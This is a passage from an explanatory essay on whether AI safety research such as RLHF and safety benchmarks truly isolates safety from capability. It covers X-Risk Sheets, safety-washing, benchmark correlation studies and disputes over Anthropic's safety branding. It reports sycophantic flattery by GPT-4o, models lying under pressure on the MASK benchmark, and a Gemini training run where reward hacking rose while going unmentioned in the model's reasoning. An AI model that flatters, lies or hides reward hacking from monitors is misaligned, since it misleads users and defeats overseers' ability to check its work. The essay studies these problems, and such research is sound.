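RLHF does badly here, but the answer to question 12 follows from its wording, because the list includes helpfulness and training a model to be helpful improves that. The list also mixes abilities, such as planning, with dispositions, such as following instructions. A system that plans well but ignores its instructions is dangerous, and many researchers would call the remedy alignment. Readers therefore cannot tell from a "yes" to question 12 whether RLHF has made a model smarter or only more willing to use its abilities as people ask. The paper cautions that no single answer is decisive.

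Question 8 covers whether a method sacrifices intelligence or economic value, since companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt such a method unless regulation requires it. RLHF does well on this question because customers want what it provides, which is also why it does badly on question 12. Adversarial training does badly on question 8 and well on question 12. In their completed sheet for it, Hendrycks and Mazeika count its loss of accuracy as evidence that it improves the balance, but they also note that most deployed image classifiers don't use it.

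Completing the sheets also requires judgment about side effects. To run the Jiminy Cricket experiments, the researchers sped up text generation in a popular software library, and their sheet acknowledges that this contributes to capabilities research. They still left question 12 unchecked because similar tools already existed and the marginal effect was small. A defender of RLHF could make the same argument, on a much larger scale, if other developers would soon have adopted something similar anyway.

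### What preference training changed

A better test is to measure a model before and after the training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, but its calibration got worse. By Hendrycks's own division of truthfulness, RLHF left accuracy almost unchanged and damaged calibration, one of the two safety goals.

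This result is evidence against the idea that RLHF generally makes models more intelligent, at least as measured by exams. Exams do not measure how well a model carries out open-ended requests, where users notice the difference RLHF makes. They also do not measure how often it gives harmful answers, which developers also use RLHF to reduce.

Human approval can conflict with safety. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

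A sycophantic model may represent the correct answer and still endorse the user's mistake, which makes it less honest but no less accurate, in Hendrycks's sense. Hendrycks raised part of this problem at the 2023 talk, when someone asked about lies of omission. He said that if a user asks what a model thinks of them, the truth might be terrible, and he was not sure that people would want to hear it. Training on approval gives developers little protection against sycophancy, because raters may reward flattery.

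### Christiano's defense

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends his work from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with help from AI systems, judge a model's actions by their expected consequences, then train the model toward the actions they rate highly. He expected problems with this approach because consequences are hard to evaluate and a treacherous turn could do its harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems.

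Christiano wanted to remove that first obstacle so that people would work on the others. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He also says that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it in advance, and that building it gives them practical experience they would need for almost any later method.

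Christiano does not think RLHF did much to speed up AI. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually as its commercial value grew. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

A commenter on the post objected that ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT's effect on capabilities research was equivalent to about $10 billion in investment. Christiano replied that RLHF made a modest difference to comparable models. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational design and easy public access, and to people not having realized how good language models already were.

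*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* gives some support to this reply. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that outside developers had access to the model for about ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and that OpenAI kept encouraging them to build a chat product. This suggests that the interface mattered a great deal, but it does not isolate the contribution of RLHF, because nobody released the same product without it.

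The company Conjecture disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same work. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, which AI research lacked before ChatGPT. Critics of RLHF also worry that a small early push has large effects later if progress is exponential. But exponential growth does not magnify a delay or an advance in time. If capabilities double every year, a 1% improvement brings every later milestone forward by

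log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 years

or about five days, whether it comes early or late. An early push would save more time if growth were faster than exponential, which could happen if AI systems sped up their own development.

Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF could make later progress more abrupt, because people would underestimate what models could do and then invest heavily once they found out. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he would rather have slower progress at that stage than now. Like Soares, he cares about when time is lost, but his argument supports RLHF only if people would have discovered the hidden abilities anyway.

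The wider dispute is whether safety researchers should avoid capabilities externalities at all. Critics say that doing so would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI progress. By one rough estimate, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety while ignoring side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Excluding a large share of safety topics could easily do more harm than that delay would do good.

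People on Hendrycks's side reply that researchers are poor judges of their own work's side effects, especially when competition and prestige favor capabilities work. A rule to keep externalities minimal may therefore work better in practice than case-by-case estimates, even if the real goal is a better balance. They also think researchers would give up little by following the rule. Hendrycks lists research such as detecting trojans, hidden functions that a secret trigger sets off, where better methods do not make a model better at programming. Both sides rely on guesses, and the value of RLHF depends heavily on whether it leads to methods that work on stronger systems.

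The label is less disputed. Christiano rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and says each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. For example, he favors training models to give correct answers where human judges cannot easily check them.

### Whether the distinction makes sense

In the same interview, Altman said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. A related objection to Hendrycks's lecture on the safety-capabilities balance is that some gains in alignment are capability gains by definition. If alignment means doing what the user intends, and the user of a chess program intends to win, then a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned.

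Hendrycks's preferred definition of intent alignment largely avoids this because it concerns what a system is trying to do. A weak chess program that tries to win is as well aligned in this sense as a strong one. Better chips and faster training methods can improve a system's results without changing its aims. The overlap remains for RLHF, which can teach a model both to try to follow a request and to do so competently.

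Another objection is that the distinction holds for AI systems but not for research. One can ask how capable a model is and what its goals are, but a discovery can affect both in unforeseen ways. Methods for looking inside a model could help people detect dangerous reasoning and also get better performance from it. AI critics that find errors in training data could catch misbehavior, but they also provide better data for the next model. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about where the danger lies.

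On this view, people who want to prevent misaligned AI should favor research that focuses more on rare, worst-case behavior than on average performance, and more on how models think than on how they behave. RLHF may still be useful engineering, but it fits these criteria poorly because it trains visible behavior and its ratings come mostly from ordinary cases.

Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer that their test applies to particular methods and doesn't require permanently labeling a research field. If a once-harmless method begins to advance capabilities, safety researchers can move to other work. The measurements can sort existing methods, but they are less helpful for a new idea whose main effects will come through other people's later work, as happened with RLHF.

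## Safety benchmarks, companies and safety-washing

RLHF became known as safety research partly because safety researchers developed it. Work can be labeled as safety research for this reason even if it does little for safety. Safety-washing means presenting such work, or plain capability gains, as progress in safety. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating what a company does for the environment.

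Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on July 1. He expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would describe their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were, and he thought a name would make this easier to notice. His example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the work involved collecting feedback about people's preferences.

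Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter recalled hearing it often in 2018 while working on AI ethics, mostly in Twitter conversations. A similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *beware safety washing*, was drafted before its author found Scholl's. In their paper, also from 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn of a "false perception of safety" but do not use the term in the main text.

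In the comments on Scholl's post, Hendrycks proposed the X-Risk Sheet as a remedy because it makes researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk. Another commenter expected the sheets to make things worse. The commenter argued that almost any AI paper helps with existential risk in some corner case, so researchers would learn to talk about safety whether or not their work mattered for it. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI but had given it up as irrelevant to alignment. The 2022 paper counts this kind of project as useful.

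### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that, unlike a questionnaire, doesn't depend on how honestly and carefully people answer. Hendrycks had earlier compared accuracy and anomaly detection in image classifiers, and he contributed the idea for this study, which extends that comparison to language models.

The researchers first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks helped create, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the benchmarks that differed most from model to model:

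Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, the equivalent number accounted for 78.3%. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

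Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer. They computed the correlation between safety and capability scores using Spearman's method, which compares only the order of the models. The correlation is 100% if both scores rank the models identically and −100% if the rankings are opposite. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated values below 40% as low.

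| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
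| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

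About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model. The researchers also compared safety scores with the computing power used in training for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it, and the results were mostly similar.

The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena figures support Hendrycks's complaint that people prefer smarter models, and the TruthfulQA figure supports his complaint that "truthfulness" is a new name for accuracy. The negative figures are more worrying for safety because they mean that more capable models did worse, for example by flattering users more. The WMDP result, however, nearly follows from the benchmark's design, since every correct answer about dangerous biology lowers the safety score.

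Some of the benchmarks Hendrycks helped create did not do well, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. ImageNet-A scores had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. But he also helped create MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which Ren and colleagues consider much less open to safety-washing.

ImageNet-A shows why the researchers distrust arguments based on a benchmark's purpose. It tests whether a classifier can handle difficult pictures, and for a time it may have measured something distinct from accuracy. Another test uses an algorithm to make small changes to a picture until the classifier gets it wrong. People had defended both as tests of robustness, but scores on the second test correlated negatively with accuracy (−41.8%).

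Calibration gave a similar split, this time with a mathematical explanation. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and what turns out to be true. For a model's confidence in its own answers, it breaks down into

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. Yet the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second about 0.05, where lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated only because it knows more. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, against 20.1% for the measure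 that leaves out the second term.

### What the correlations leave open

A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers leave such properties to future models and work on problems that will persist. This is sensible if the property improves enough, and soon enough. If the 2022 trend for image classifiers had continued, anomaly detection would have remained imperfect even at 100% classification accuracy, so waiting would not have been enough. A correlation also reflects only the order of the models and does not measure how much safer the best one is than the worst.

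A correlation across models also does not measure the effect of a particular method. The study acknowledges that the Brier score is a fair way to compare two calibration methods if researchers apply them to the same model and its accuracy stays the same. Ren and colleagues object that norms of controlling for capability tend to erode. Early research on corrupted images used measures that controlled for it, but later work drifted back to ones that did not. Researchers in anomaly detection, however, commonly keep the model fixed. The study did not cover that field, which Ren and colleagues thought had no well-established benchmarks.

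GPQA was designed partly for experiments on scalable oversight, in which people try to get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. These experiments test how well people judge the answers, whereas Ren and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions alone. Their 77.7% figure shows that GPQA scores are poor evidence of safety, but not that every oversight method tested on GPQA questions is capabilities research. They are right, though, that much of the work called scalable oversight has become work on mathematics and question answering.

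The low correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, an observed value of 30% would be compatible with a true value from about −10% to 60%. Many of the models were related, such as two sizes of Llama 3, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change, because a new method could strengthen or weaken the correlation between a safety property and capability.

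Their boldest conclusion is that alignment theory, which reasons from large-scale risks down to research problems, is a "counterproductive" guide for machine learning. The correlations show that popular alignment benchmarks isolate alignment poorly. A theorist could accept this and blame the benchmarks rather than the theory, since asking users which chatbot they prefer is a poor test of whether a system has dangerous goals.

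### Separating honesty from accuracy

The study recommended designing safety benchmarks that do not reward capability. Several of the same researchers, including Hendrycks, tried to do this for honesty with MASK, a benchmark they released in 2025. TruthfulQA only compares a model's answers with the facts, so it cannot distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. MASK also establishes what the model believes.

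The benchmark has more than 1,000 scenarios, each with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. For example, the model might act as a company's publicist when a customer asks whether the company's product has ever failed a safety test. The researchers record the answer. They also ask for the same fact several times without the pressure and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the publicist's answer with the belief.

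Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure, including some with high scores on older truthfulness tests. This supports the view that honesty needs separate work.

The method assumes that a model reveals its beliefs when it has no obvious reason to hide them, so a model that told the same lie in both settings would pass. Some of the lies may reflect obedience, since the prompt gives the model a role in which lying is useful. Obedient lies are still a problem for the customer, but a developer would fix them differently from a tendency to deceive for the model's own ends.

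### When the measure improves and the behavior does not

Factors other than capability can also make a safety score misleading. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking in its reasoning during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who judged safety by reading that reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

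But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number never mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

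The run was small, and the model did not become part of any product, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used it to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's disclosure is the opposite of safety-washing, but a less careful company could have reported only the 61%. The correlations in the 2024 study would not have exposed the mistake, because the improvement in the score did not come from greater capability.

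### Companies and the race for safety's sake

Ren and colleagues attribute safety-washing partly to public relations, the wish to please grantmakers, and the habit of treating anything by a safety team as safety research. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric. The questions in that part include enough information to answer correctly, so they mostly test reading. Scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and BBQ's makers had included these questions only for comparison with the ones that test bias.

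It is easy to check whether a benchmark is being misused, but much harder to judge a company that says it builds powerful AI for the sake of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that a well-meaning team should race ahead of less careful ones. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has become the most prominent test of that argument.

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson says Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which it gets AI companies to compete on safety by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. This strategy does not depend on Anthropic staying ahead. There is some evidence that other companies follow its lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks for managing severe risks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, though governments were asking for such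 documents too.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. One critic reads the new policy as committing the company to hold back only when it is in the lead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

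On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It mainly objects that Anthropic warns humans could lose control of recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own more capable successors), "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. The accusation is close to one of safety-washing, though the statement does not use that term.

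Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety objected more specifically that Anthropic was pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had weakened its scaling policy, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hendrycks warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signers included Nate Soares, who had disputed differential development on other grounds, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24 and described the center as leading the effort. The center's press release on the day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), had said only that the center "joined" the coalition.

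Hendrycks has his own ties to the industry. He became a safety adviser in 2023 to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic founded by Elon Musk, and in 2024 to the data company Scale AI. He took a symbolic one-dollar salary for each role. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company, also signed the statement. These connections are a reason to scrutinize the choice of target, but they do not make the charges false, and readers can check most of the charges against public documents.

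The change to the scaling policy is on record, and Anthropic defends it. The company also acknowledges the danger, and warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The lobbying charge is more open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill the company had drafted was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

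City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic in September of "gambling with our lives", the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It pointed to its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Even if the claim is true, it only compares Anthropic with other companies, and a company can have better safeguards than its rivals while also speeding up the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the likeliest company "to get everyone killed". That view may reflect how advanced Anthropic's models are as much as how careful the company is.

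Such disputes are hard to settle because, as a commenter on *beware safety washing* pointed out, outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for research do not help much here, because nobody can observe how fast or how safely AI would have developed without Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, and inadequate to those who think the problem is much harder.

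Anthropic has also called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development across the industry, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A binding agreement of that kind would remove the reason the company gave in February for dropping its own commitments. Anthropic's efforts to secure such an agreement, and what it is willing to give up for it, would be better evidence of the company's priorities than its branding.
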